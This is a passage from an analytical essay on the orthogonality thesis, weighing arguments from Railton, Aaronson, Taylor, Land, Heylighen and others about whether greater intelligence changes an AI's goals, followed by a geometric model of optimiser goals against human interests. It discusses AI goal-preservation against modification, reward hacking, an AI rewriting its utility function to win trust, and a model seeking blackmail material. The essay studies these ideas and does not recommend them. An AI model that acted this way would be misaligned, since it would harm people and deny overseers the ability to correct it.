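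Dung also discusses the philosopher Peter Railton, who cites evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. Railton suggests that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to ethical considerations may depend on each other. If so, it would be hard to remove a highly intelligent system's ability to respond to ethical considerations without damaging its ability to respond to facts. Dung replies that moral ability is different from moral motivation. This reply works if "responding" to someone's pain means only noticing that it matters morally. If it also means caring about the pain, Railton's hypothesis covers motivation too, and Dung's distinction does not answer it. In that case, the hypothesis would make an amoral superintelligence unlikely, though still possible.

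Dung makes his most original point by granting, for the sake of argument, strong internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. He then considers amoralists, people who understand moral theory very well but are completely unmoved by it. A professor of moral philosophy could be one. Strong internalists usually accept that such people exist but deny that the professor is making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because the professor uses "ought" only to report what other people call obligatory.

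Strong internalism likewise allows a superintelligence to say killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the machine did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong, which, as Dung says, is not comforting. The realist's argument therefore has a problem with what "know" means. If knowing a moral fact takes only the understanding that the professor has, a superintelligence would surely know it but might not be moved by it. If knowing also requires motivation, a superintelligence that knew the moral facts would be moved by them, but its intelligence would no longer guarantee that it knew them.

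Some philosophers would disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who think that moral beliefs can motivate without a prior desire attribute failures of motivation to failures of understanding. On this view, the unmoved professor has missed something, and a machine that missed it too would be less than superintelligent. This is probably the realist's best reply, but it depends partly on what counts as superintelligence. The missing understanding might be of no use for predicting events, designing factories or outwitting people, in which case the machine could be just as dangerous without it.

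Dung also offers a tentative argument from machine learning. Designers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward they specify, even though this may lead to pointless behaviour, such as circling endlessly in a video game to collect points. He leaves open whether every such reward could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence.

### Does education improve people's goals?

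Even if an immoral superintelligence is possible, it might be rare. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a 2023 essay, argues for this by comparing the paperclip maximiser to a reasoner who is brilliant in every other way but thinks evolution is false. Such a person is imaginable, and a few exist, but the essay argues that nobody should expect a highly intelligent reasoner to reject evolution.

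The author mainly argues that general reasoning goes far beyond what evolution selected it for. It has let people see that indifference to future Tuesdays makes no sense, and overcome moral reactions that came only from disgust. A machine capable of taking over the world would have to know a good deal of mathematics. If it can discover mathematical truths, which are not facts about the physical world, the author sees no reason why it could not also discover moral truths. The author is about 85% confident in moral realism and around 50% confident in the orthogonality thesis, and still thinks there is about an 8% chance that AI will end humanity.

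The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. He credits it with broadening our sympathies and helping to abolish slavery and emancipate women. If intelligence and goals were unrelated in practice, he says, we should prefer anyone who did not share our values to remain ignorant. He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some brilliant people care mostly about heroin, but he thinks it normally takes some effort to separate intelligence and goals that far. He calls this view the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis".

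Aaronson also describes the Second World War as a test of orthogonality on the scale of a civilisation. He argues that the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted the better scientists and thinkers, and that most of the academics who became Nazis were second-rate. This is a poor test, because many of the leading physicists on the Allied side were Jewish and had to flee the Nazis regardless of their moral insight, and because the winning side also included Stalin's Soviet Union.

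The point about education in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* is harder to dismiss. One commenter argued that knowledge seems to improve people because most of them already have some moral goals. A child who learns that stealing causes real suffering may stop because they already care about suffering, but a psychopath who learned the same fact would not. Education could also make an unintelligent paperclip maximiser better at its goal, by teaching it that it can make paperclips from people's atoms. The author replied that people learn which things are worth having as well as how to get them. That may be true, but all the evidence for it comes from humans, nearly all of whom start out with some sympathy for others.

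The comparison with mathematics also has a weakness, because a mistake in arithmetic spoils a machine's plans, whereas a mistake about the value of paperclips does not. Another commenter, who was sympathetic to Parfit, added that reasoning mainly makes a set of beliefs more coherent. There may be many coherent moral outlooks, so an agent that starts with the wrong beliefs could reason flawlessly and never reach the true outlook.

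Another commenter imagined an AI that had discovered every true moral norm but had not been built to follow them, so it would know what was right and still do wrong. The essay's author agreed that the argument needs moral norms to be motivating in themselves as well as true, and defended that claim by appeal to Future-Tuesday-Indifference, which a fully rational person would supposedly give up. But the dispute is about whether a very intelligent agent must be rational in that sense. Readers who already accept all three of the realist's premises have good reason to worry less about AI, but the essay gives other readers little reason to accept the premise about motivation.

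### Would the true morality be good for people?

If the realist is right and every superintelligence will follow the true morality, then its makers could not control it, as Armstrong argued. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that it would be morally obliged to disobey any of their demands that conflicted with that morality. How people fared would depend on what the true morality requires.

Acting morally might require human extinction. Häggström points to a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) on hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. If that theory is true, a moral superintelligence would have strong reason to convert as much matter as possible into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are very unlikely to be that arrangement,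 so the machine would convert our matter too.

Bostrom proposed a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the machine converts the other hundred billion or so galaxies into matter optimised for pleasure. But a machine that fully accepted hedonistic utilitarianism would have no moral reason to leave a whole galaxy to less efficient minds. Häggström says people could choose the compromise only if hedonistic utilitarianism were true but not every superintelligence had to obey it, so that designers still had some say over a superintelligence's values.

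Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments for the view that human extinction would be ethically best, though they do not endorse it. They add that extinction might come about without harming anyone. In that case, they say, we should probably not call it a "risk". Dung similarly says that if our extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. That may be right, but an outcome that people ought to accept can still be bad for them, as it is for someone who rightly gives up his life to save a thousand strangers.

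Humans would fare better under some other moral theories. If people have a right not to be killed for the benefit of others, a moral superintelligence would respect that right, although it might still make them give up things they value, such as eating animals. Lu thinks that if there are universal moral truths, people and AIs that reflect openly on their principles could come to agree on some of those truths, at least until the AIs far surpass us in moral ability. After that, people might be unable to tell whether an AI had made a moral discovery or a terrible mistake.

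In the valley, a machine that followed hedonistic utilitarianism would give full weight to the villagers' thirst, but it would still divert the river if the water could produce enough pleasure elsewhere.

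## Does becoming more intelligent change what an agent wants?

Even a superintelligence that no moral truth could motivate might change its goals for some other reason as it became more intelligent. Most arguments for such a change start from a gap in the usual short argument that it would keep its goals.

It is the point that Häggström made about reflection: an agent can judge a proposed new goal only by its present one. If the mill's AI has a utility function U₁, which counts paperclips, it will switch to U₂, which counts thumbtacks, only if

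E[ U₁ | change to U₂ ] > E[ U₁ | keep U₁ ]

An AI that wants to make paperclips has a reason to keep that goal, because it would rarely make as many if it came to want thumbtacks instead. Bostrom calls this motive "goal-content integrity". It applies only to final goals, so the AI would still drop an instrumental goal, such as buying a certain grade of steel, as soon as it learned of a better way to make paperclips. Bostrom suggests that for software this motive may be more basic than survival. A program that can copy itself loses little when someone deletes one copy, so long as something with the same goals carries on.

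The inequality can still hold if the change affects something besides the agent's own later choices. Bostrom gives four kinds of case. An agent might delete part of its utility function because storing it takes more resources than that part is likely to be worth. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Other agents might care what its goals are, which gives it a reason to please or frustrate them. Or they might be able to see its goals and treat it accordingly.

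People often let their final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those goals are. But Bostrom points out that we also change them knowingly. Someone who decides to have a child may not much like children at the time, but expect to love their own child for its own sake. They may want to become someone who cares in this way, or they may want to be a parent and accept the new goal that comes with it.

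### Goals that other agents can see

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops the case in which others can see an agent's goals. It describes a game between an AI and a person called Alice, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. The AI promises Alice a reward for help that would bring it 10 extra paperclips, and the reward would use up 3. Once she has helped, the AI does better by withholding the reward (10 paperclips) than by giving it (7). Alice foresees this and does not help, so the AI gets nothing.

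Now suppose the AI rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise counts as a loss of 5 paperclips, and lets Alice inspect the result. After she has helped, paying is worth 7 and cheating is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so the AI will pay. Alice can see this, so she helps, and the AI ends up with 7 paperclips instead of none, which makes the change worthwhile by its original standard.

An AI has reason to change its goals to win others' trust only if it expects to do better by its old utility function, it cares how others treat it, and they can at least partly observe its goals. It could sometimes rely on its reputation instead. But an AI that can rewrite itself could cheat today and make itself trustworthy tomorrow, so it has less to lose by cheating, and others will trust its reputation less.

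Miller and colleagues argue that a more intelligent AI will understand game theory better and so make different changes to its utility function, which means its final goals will come to depend on its intelligence. An AI much more powerful than anyone else has no reason to make such changes, but one that faces a few strong rivals will probably make some concessions to them. In the most extreme case they consider, many AIs with the same technology compete for scarce resources, a slight disadvantage is fatal, and nobody can agree to limit the competition. Each AI gives a fraction p of the weight in its utility function to influencing the others, for example by being a reliable ally, and the rest to whatever it originally wanted. If a higher p always brings more resources, competition pushes p towards 1. The survivors might then have almost the same utility function, although a stable mixture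 of aggressive and passive agents is also possible.

An agent that changes its goals step by step can end up badly off by its original standard. In one example, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each agrees to value both objects equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because the extra thumbtacks are worth it by their new standard, and the former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have protected itself by refusing in advance any change that was worse by an earlier standard. But an ally would have less reason to trust an agent that could still reject changes because of its old goals.

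None of this refutes weak orthogonality. Miller and colleagues accept that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in some environment, which is all weak orthogonality requires. Their argument is more of a problem for strong orthogonality, because Yudkowsky would count any special difficulty in keeping a goal as evidence against that thesis, and an agent with enough rivals might be unable to compete if it cared only about paperclips. But this difficulty comes from the rivals, and an agent that cared only about human welfare would find it just as hard to compete.

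### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

The agent discussed so far has a utility function that it can inspect, compare with others and replace. Jessica Taylor doubts that agents in general have one. In her obliqueness thesis, published in 2024, she rejects both strong orthogonality and the opposite "diagonality thesis", which holds that final goals tend to converge to a single point as intelligence increases. She thinks that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading all agents to the same ones. On her view, agents do not divide neatly into beliefs that converge through reasoning and values that stay unchanged.

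Taylor reads strong orthogonality as implying something about the length of the shortest program for an agent:

length(agent) ≈ length(intelligence) + length(goal) + a constant

This would be false if some goals could reuse parts of the machinery for thinking. A mind that works by finding analogies between mathematical structures could represent a goal about such structures with little extra code, but it would need a separate definition of a paperclip. The usual way of assigning prior probabilities favours shorter programs, so an intelligent agent would be more likely to have some goals than others. This is a fair objection to the equation, but the amount of code saved might be tiny, since a definition of "paperclip" is presumably very short compared with a program for a superintelligence.

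Taylor's argument from bounded rationality concerns agents with limited computing power, which means all real agents. They cannot calculate expected utility exactly in a complicated world, and a simple agent's preferences may not fit any utility function. Suppose an agent prefers steel to brass, brass to copper and copper to steel. A trader could charge it a penny for each swap and repeat the cycle until it had no money left. A more intelligent agent would tend to notice the problem and fix it, so preferences tend to be more consistent in more intelligent agents. Taylor concludes that strong orthogonality is false and weak orthogonality doubtful.

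Agents face some pressure to become consistent, but it is limited. Bostrom notes that an agent with inconsistent beliefs has little reason to remove every inconsistency if it doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker who could exploit them. Consistency also restricts how an agent's preferences fit together much more than what they are about. An agent can consistently want as many paperclips as possible. Weak orthogonality is a claim about *almost* any goal, so it can still hold even if circular preferences are ruled out.

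Taylor's argument does reveal a gap in the argument for stability. To remove the circle in its preferences, the metal trader's customer must reverse at least one of them, and its old preferences may not determine which. Afterwards it will want something more definite, but it may have had no earlier goal for the change to preserve.

### Trading beliefs for utilities

Taylor also argues that an agent's beliefs can't be separated from its values by observing its behaviour. Suppose the mill's AI must choose between two furnaces before it knows whether the summer will be wet or dry. Furnace *a* makes 4 million paperclips in a wet summer and 1 million in a dry one. Furnace *b* makes 1 million in a wet summer and 3 million in a dry one. The AI thinks wet and dry summers are equally likely, and its utility is the number of paperclips in millions. A second AI thinks a wet summer is twice as likely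 as a dry one, but assigns half as much utility to paperclips made in a wet summer. Both AIs would choose furnace *a*, despite their different beliefs and values.

| | Wet summer | Dry summer | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First AI: probability** | 1/2 | 1/2 | |
| Furnace *a* | 4 | 1 | 5/2 |
| Furnace *b* | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **Second AI: probability** | 2/3 | 1/3 | |
| Furnace *a* | 2 | 1 | 5/3 |
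| Furnace *b* | 1/2 | 3 | 4/3 |

The second AI's expected utilities are both 2/3 of the first AI's, so both AIs choose furnace *a*. The same trick works for any number of states and actions. Multiply the probability of each state s by any positive number k(s), divide every utility in that state by k(s), and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

P′(s) = k(s) · P(s) / Z,  U′(action, s) = U(action, s) / k(s),  where Z = Σ k(s) · P(s)

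The k(s) terms cancel, and every expected utility is divided by the same number Z, which is 3/2 in the example. If both AIs saw the same new evidence, such as a weather forecast, and updated their probabilities correctly, they would still rank the furnaces in the same order as each other.

Someone who sees only an agent's choices cannot always tell whether they come from an unusual belief or an unusual value. Because strong orthogonality is unlikely to hold for beliefs, Taylor infers that it is unlikely to hold for values either. She considers this inference weaker than her argument from bounded rationality, and it has two problems.

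The second AI values a million paperclips at 1 in a dry summer and 1/2 in a wet one, so it does not simply want paperclips. If we know that an agent's utility depends only on the number of paperclips, we can rule out this description of it. We can make the trade-off in full only if we let the value of an outcome vary with the state of the world in which it occurs.

The other problem is that two descriptions of an agent at one time do not show that the agent will change. The first AI could learn a lot about the weather and still count paperclips forever. The example does not count against weak orthogonality, and it counts against the strong form only if there is a further reason to think that an agent's values change as it reasons.

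### Beliefs that never settle

Taylor bases a further reason on logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It works like a betting market in which a growing number of programs bet on statements and a theorem prover settles the bets as it finds proofs. The market's prices serve as the probabilities, and over time they become consistent with the proofs and with one another.

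Some bets in a logical inductor's market never pay out because, by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent theory of arithmetic with a computable list of axioms leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Logical inductors can assign different probabilities to such a statement, which is why Taylor rejects full convergence. These probabilities are hard to treat as the fixed, value-like part of the agent, because it is hard to know in advance which statements are undecidable, and their prices also move as the market makes them consistent with everything else. Taylor expects that if a designer added a symbol to stand for utility, the agent's judgements about it would shift in the same way.

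Whether this changes what the agent wants depends on how the designer defines the symbol. If it stands for the number of paperclips, the agent can revise its estimate and still want the same thing. If the definition doesn't fully specify what is valuable, further thought may partly settle what the agent values. Human values are plausibly underspecified in this way, and the values of a machine that acquires its goals through training may be too. The argument therefore makes it doubtful that minds usually have a separate, fixed goal, which weakens strong orthogonality as a description of minds. It does not show that a mind with such a goal would be impossible to build.

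Taylor adds that designs that keep beliefs and goals separate tend to fail when they have enough computing power. An agent that searches vast numbers of programs for good predictors may find one with goals of its own, which then manipulates its predictions to take control. Designers should worry about this, but the program that took over might still have a simple, stable goal.

She also argues that thinking changes people's values, because those who have thought longest about certain puzzles are more likely to accept conclusions that others find absurd, such as that most people are far too cautious when they bet. This may be evidence for her view, but it could also be that people who like such conclusions keep thinking about the puzzles for longer.

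### When the world turns out to be different

An agent's goal refers to particular things, and the agent may change its view of what exists as it becomes more intelligent. Philosophers and computer scientists call an agent's view of what kinds of things exist its ontology. Miller and colleagues mention an AI that wants as many souls as possible to go to heaven, and then works out that there is no heaven. Its goal then does not determine what it should do next.

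The obvious remedy is translation. If f converts a description of the world in the new terms into one in the old terms, the agent can go on using its old utility function:

U_new(x) = U_old( f(x) )

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that an agent might rewrite its goal to fit a new understanding of the world. But several translations may fit equally well. An agent that once thought of paperclips as bits of bent wire, and now thinks in terms of atoms, has to decide how many atoms can be missing and whether a clip too small to hold paper still counts. The argument for goal stability implies that the agent will want to translate its goal faithfully, but not that there is only one faithful translation. Taylor doubts that anyone has found a satisfactory general method for translating goals, and suggests that paperclips are a natural thing to care about at roughly human intelligence and become less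 natural above it.

In an online discussion of these ideas, one commenter objected that people cope with such changes easily, since physics students who learn quantum mechanics do not usually lose their taste in art or their interest in sex. Another replied that people who stop believing in an all-powerful, good God may change their goals a great deal. The difference seems to be that the physics students still believe paintings exist, while the former believers no longer think there is a God to care about. Paperclips seem more like paintings, because an AI would still find them in a world of atoms. However, a maximiser might exploit unclear cases by making the smallest objects that its translation of the goal allowed it to count as paperclips.

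Weak orthogonality could exclude goals about things that do not exist and still hold for the rest. The problem is more serious for strong orthogonality, because some goals, but not others, take work to translate into a better theory of the world, beyond the work of computing how to achieve them.

Taylor's rough guess is that values and intelligence are about 3 degrees apart, where 90 would be fully orthogonal. She admits that it is unclear what question she is answering with this number. Her arguments support some dependence of values on intelligence, but they would hold equally well if that dependence were slight, so none of them supports such a small angle. As a commenter replied, it still matters which goals people give an AI as long as superintelligences can end up with different values and only some of those values are acceptable to us.

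### Intelligence as the goal

The British philosopher Nick Land believes that intelligent agents converge on the same goal, intelligence itself. He starts from the "basic AI drives" described by the researcher Steve Omohundro, which include self-preservation, efficiency, acquiring resources and creativity. Most writers treat these as instrumental goals, but Land claims that they "exhaust the domain of real purposes". He argues that nature has only ever produced final goals by exaggerating instrumental ones, and that the drive to become more intelligent is the one that improves all the others.

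Malcolm Pollack, who quotes Land's argument in *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017), finds the historical claim plausible. Our love of justice or of our friends may well have begun as an adaptation that helped spread our genes. But Pollack adds that if nature is all there is, people are free to choose whatever goals they like, including the health and happiness of human societies. Land's history seems to support the orthogonality thesis. If a means can become an end, then evolution, which has no goals, has produced creatures who value music, chess and their grandchildren for their own sake. These final goals vary widely, and few of them are about intelligence.

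Defenders of the argument for stability imagine Gandhi refusing a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee the murders and objects to them now. Land replies by imagining a different pill, which would make Gandhi far more intelligent and might also change his values in ways he could understand only after taking it. Gandhi could not then compare his present goals with his later ones when deciding whether to take it.

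This is a real difficulty for an agent that wants to improve itself, but the agent need not take the pill. A paperclip maximiser would weigh the extra paperclips a more intelligent successor might make against the risk that the successor would not want to make any. It might decline the pill, or improve itself in small steps and check its goals after each one. Land replies that such a cautious agent would lose to one that took it.

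### Would narrow goals lose the competition?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, published in April 2026, tries to turn Land's view into an argument about competition. Its author accepts weak orthogonality and doubts only that an AI that can improve itself would keep a narrow goal it happened to acquire in training.

The main argument is that keeping a narrow goal puts an agent at a disadvantage. A paperclip maximiser that is trying to take over the world must learn physics and strategy like any rival. It must also keep translating between its best theory of the world and the idea of a bent piece of wire, treat that idea as final even after learning that it was an accident of training, and reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. An agent that directly values intelligence and keeping its options open has none of these extra burdens. The author expects such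 an agent to win if the competition is ruthless enough.

Small burdens do add up in such a race. Suppose one agent doubles its resources every round, while another carries a 1% burden and so multiplies its resources by only 1.98. After 100 rounds the second agent has 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% as much as the first, and after 1,000 rounds it has less than a hundredth of 1%. But a patient paperclip maximiser could put all its resources into growth and delay making paperclips until it had no serious rivals. Its only burden would then be storing its goal and protecting it from change, which might be far less than 1%. The essay's author accepts that an agent can pursue knowledge and resources as means, but replies that selection also favours agents whose motives hold up under reflection and surprise. The essay contains no measurements showing that narrow goals hold up less well, or by how much.

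A more basic objection is that competition does not always reward intelligence. One commenter pointed out that ants are very successful, and suggested that a world of agents that copy quickly and need few resources might favour swarms of simple ones. The author answered that ants are not competing to control the future, and that people could change the environment faster than ants could adapt. Another commenter argued that thinking uses energy, so selection works against any intelligence that uses more than it helps to obtain. Once there were no new sources of energy to discover, the winners might be simple self-copying space probes that spread and consume like locusts. Others replied that human intelligence has gained far more than it uses. That is true, but a Darwinian argument supports whatever copies and maintains itself best, which may not be the most intelligent agent.

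The author thinks the best objection is that an AI with a narrow goal might need to win only once, after which it could prevent any rival from arising. The author replies that controlling everything for ever is a very hard problem, because the winner would have to make repairs, police its successors and foresee threats. This shows that the winner would still need intelligence, but not that it would come to want intelligence for its own sake, and without competitors it would face much less pressure to do so.

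Critics also complained that the essay attacks a view that hardly anyone holds. People who worry about AI alignment have long said that preserving a goal through self-improvement and changes of ontology takes great care, which is one of their main reasons for thinking alignment is hard. If an agent would lose a goal about paperclips through such changes, it should also lose a goal about human welfare, which is more complicated and probably harder to translate into a new ontology.

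The selection argument is compatible with weak orthogonality, as its author intends. If keeping some goals really does put an agent at a special disadvantage, strong orthogonality is false. But most of the essay is about a different claim, a prediction of which agents training and competition will produce, and someone could reject that prediction and still think strong orthogonality is true. The author says that evidence about AI systems could settle part of the question, and would count it as evidence against the essay if increasingly capable models kept their literal training targets through major changes in their concepts.

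### Values as a guide to what matters

Francis Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026) also starts from evolution but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Land's. The sense of taste illustrates Heylighen's claim that knowledge and values evolved together. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry, which stops the harmful behaviour before natural selection does so by killing the animal. The taste is both a judgement that the berry is bad and a prediction that eating it will cause illness. Organisms have built up many such mechanisms, which often conflict, and Heylighen thinks no single utility function could replace them.

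Heylighen's reason is the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless possible events are relevant to a decision. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each turn and about 60 turns has roughly 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer could examine them all, so any intelligence has to ignore nearly everything, and Heylighen says that its values determine what it attends to. An agent that judged every possible step only by its effect on the number of paperclips would never finish evaluating its options.

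According to Heylighen, large language models (systems trained to predict text) avoid this problem by learning what people find relevant. Because human writing expresses human values, the models absorb those values along with the facts. He says there is zero probability that a model asked for the best way to make paperclips would propose using human flesh. That is too confident, and it is hard to reconcile with his own warning that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss.

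The chess figures also show how Heylighen's argument can go wrong. Chess programs beat every human player without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences because they are good at telling which moves are worth considering. Their methods for doing this serve no value except winning. Heylighen's answer is that such shortcuts work only in narrow fields and that an agent in the open world needs a much broader sense of what is relevant. That is plausible, but an agent can pay attention to people without caring about them. A burglar watches closely for when a family goes out, and the AI at the mill might study the villagers carefully to predict whether they would sabotage its dam.

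In its strongest form, Heylighen's argument challenges even weak orthogonality, since it implies that an agent with one overriding goal could not be very intelligent. The argument succeeds against an agent that examines every possibility, but weak orthogonality does not require such an agent, because a maximiser could use shortcuts. The argument is more effective against strong orthogonality when applied to AI that learns to think from human writing. Leaving such a machine with roughly human values may take less work than replacing them with the goal of making paperclips. Experiments are needed to establish what today's models have learned.

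Heylighen and Land disagree mainly about what will select AI systems. Heylighen thinks that people select them for usefulness, so he sees no reason for the systems to develop a drive for power. Land and his followers expect the systems to compete with one another for resources. Both kinds of selection could operate at once, for instance if companies competed to sell agents good at acquiring money for their customers.

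### Convergence without concern for people

If intelligence and goals are linked, whether that is good for people depends on which goals greater intelligence produces. An agent can have consistent preferences and still be indifferent to people. Miller and colleagues imagine agents in fierce competition that care about influencing their peers. People would matter to such agents only while people were strong enough to count as peers. Taylor says explicitly that her thesis does not imply that superintelligences will be good, and the selection essay predicts that a real one might be utterly indifferent to whether we survive.

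Heylighen offers more hope, but it rests on what the machine learned from people rather than on greater intelligence itself. His argument gives no assurance about a machine that learned to think another way, or that later rewrote the values it had absorbed.

An agent that wanted only to become more intelligent would be no safer for a village than one that wanted only to make paperclips. It would need many computers, and it could take water from the village's river to cool them, just as the paperclip maker could take water to cool a furnace.

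## If a goal ignores people, what will pursuing it do to them?

The AI at the mill could make more paperclips by diverting the river, which would harm the village, or by draining the marsh, which would help the village. A powerful optimiser would have far more options, too many for anyone to check one at a time. We can still use a little geometry to describe how its goal and human interests relate across all of them.

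### Two goals as two directions

Suppose a list of n numbers, such as the height of the river, the air temperature and the amount of steel in a warehouse, describes the state of the world. A change to the world adds something to each number, so we can picture it as an arrow in n-dimensional space. Among all small changes of the same length, one raises the optimiser's score the most, and we call its direction A. If we set aside conflicts between people for now and treat human interests as a single quantity, we can define H as the direction that raises that quantity the most.

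Let a and h be arrows of length 1 in these two directions. In suitable units, a small change v raises the optimiser's score by the dot product a · v and raises human interests by h · v. A dot product is positive if the angle between the arrows is less than 90 degrees, zero if they are at right angles, and negative if the angle is wider. The dot product a · h equals c, the cosine of the angle between a and h, which is 1 if the two goals agree exactly and −1 if they are exactly opposed.

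- Unless A and H point exactly the same way, some change helps the optimiser and harms people. The change a − h raises the optimiser's score by 1 − c and lowers human interests by the same amount.
- Unless A and H are exactly opposed, some change helps both. The change a + h raises the optimiser's score and human interests by 1 + c each.
- If A and H are independent, in the sense that they lie along different lines, some change helps the optimiser and leaves people alone. The change a − ch raises the optimiser's score by 1 − c² and has no effect on human interests.

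Neutral changes therefore exist, but the optimiser has no reason to choose them. If all changes of a given length are equally easy to make, it will move along a, and human interests will change by c for each unit of distance, which is zero only if the two directions are exactly at right angles. A neutral change of the same length would achieve √(1 − c²) of the maximum gain, or 99.995% if c is 0.01. In that case, a maximiser that could make a million extra paperclips by ignoring people could make 999,950 while leaving their interests unchanged, but it would choose the million.

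This argument assumes that the optimiser can make any small change. A mill whose only options were to divert the river or drain the marsh would have no neutral way to make more paperclips.

### When can two goals never conflict?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved a similar result for reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives numerical rewards for what it does. Designers usually have to reward a proxy, a simplified stand-in for what they really want. "Reward hacking" happens when an agent does well by the proxy and badly by the true standard. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

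J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the expected total rewards under the two functions, perhaps with later rewards counting for less. If no such pair of policies exists, the two functions never conflict and are called unhackable.

The main theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, where the reward depends only on the current step. It also requires the set of available policies to contain an open set. Roughly, this means that for some available policy, every policy with slightly different action probabilities is also available. Under these conditions, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the available policies identically or at least one gives every policy the same score. Restricting the agent to policies that come close to the best proxy score does not help, because that set also contains an open set.

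The theorem holds for much the same reason as the argument about arrows. A policy's total reward is another dot product, the sum of the reward for each action in each state times how often the policy is expected to take that action there. In an open set, the agent can shift these frequencies slightly in every direction the environment permits, so any difference between the two reward functions will cause a conflict somewhere.

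The result changes if the agent has only a finite list of policies and at least two of them differ in these frequencies. For any reward function, there is then another that never conflicts with it, is not equivalent to it, and does not score all policies the same. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. A reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, never conflicts with the owner's wishes. A reward for the attic alone does, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would prefer the two rooms.

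Even the reward for two rooms is safe only because the robot can't leave its choice to chance. Suppose it could toss a coin and clean the attic only on heads. It would earn a reward of 1/2 on average for this and 0 for cleaning the kitchen, while the owner values the two options at 1/2 and 1. The reward would then favour the coin toss, although the owner would rather have the kitchen cleaned.

If one reward function counts paperclips and the other measures human interests, the theorem implies that the optimiser will prefer some policy that is worse for people to one that is better, but not that it will ever face that choice. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, partly because it treats the two functions symmetrically. By that definition, a dishwashing reward is hackable if some policy would solve climate change but leave the dishes dirty, even though a dishwasher's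 failure to find that policy is no cause for concern.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict definition that is closer to the question of neutrality. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes it, a proxy must be correlated with the true reward under some reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Correlated Proxies* notes that optimising the proxy can break the correlation that made it look like a good guide.

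### A worked example

How much the optimiser affects people depends on how closely the two directions align and how far it goes. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose the world has 10,000 dimensions, and A and H point in random directions. If we choose the axes so that A lies along one of them, the cosine of the angle between A and H is the coordinate on that axis of h, the vector of length 1 in the direction of H. The squares of h's 10,000 coordinates add up to 1, so each square is 1/10,000 on average. The typical size of the cosine is the square root of this, 0.01, and it is as likely to be negative as positive. If the optimiser takes a step of length 1 along A, human interests rise or fall by about 0.01, so the two goals are almost at right angles and the optimiser is very nearly neutral.

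Now suppose that leaving present conditions also costs people something, whatever the direction, and that this cost is 0.0005 times the square of the distance, d:

change in human interests = ±0.01d − 0.0005d²

| Distance | First effect | Cost of leaving present conditions | Total if A happens to favour people | Total if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.01 | 0.0005 | +0.0095 | −0.0105 |
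| 10 | ±0.1 | 0.05 | +0.05 | −0.15 |
| 20 | ±0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 100 | ±1 | 5 | −4 | −6 |

At distance 1, leaving present conditions does little harm in itself, and the optimiser is about as likely to help people as to harm them. At distance 100, it harms them whether or not A favours them. If A does favour them, they gain most at distance 10 and are back where they started at distance 20. Someone who saw only the early stages might reasonably conclude that the optimiser was good for people.

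Leaving people no worse off at distance 100 would reduce the optimiser's score by less than 0.2%, whether the cosine was positive or negative. The optimiser would have to tilt its path slightly towards H, enough to give people a benefit of 5 to offset the loss of 5. An optimiser that gave human interests even a modest weight would probably accept that reduction, but an indifferent one would not.

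The argument depends mostly on the assumption that moving away from present conditions harms people. Without it, the effect on people would grow in proportion to the distance moved and would be a benefit half the time. The assumption is plausible for things that people need within a narrow range, such as temperature and oxygen levels, where a large change in either direction is deadly. It is also plausible because people have spent thousands of years arranging their surroundings to suit themselves.

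It fails where present conditions are bad, since people in a famine may gain a great deal from a large change. It also fails if the optimiser's changes affect nobody. For example, a machine that rearranges rocks on an uninhabited moon moves a long way in this space without harming anyone. People might also adapt, so that the harm from change levels off. If that harm never rose above 0.5, an optimiser at distance 100 would leave people 0.5 better off or 1.5 worse off, depending on the sign of the cosine.

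Real goals are also not random directions. Competition for resources could make the cosine negative, and a shared need for working power stations could make it positive.

### Goals that contain no information about people

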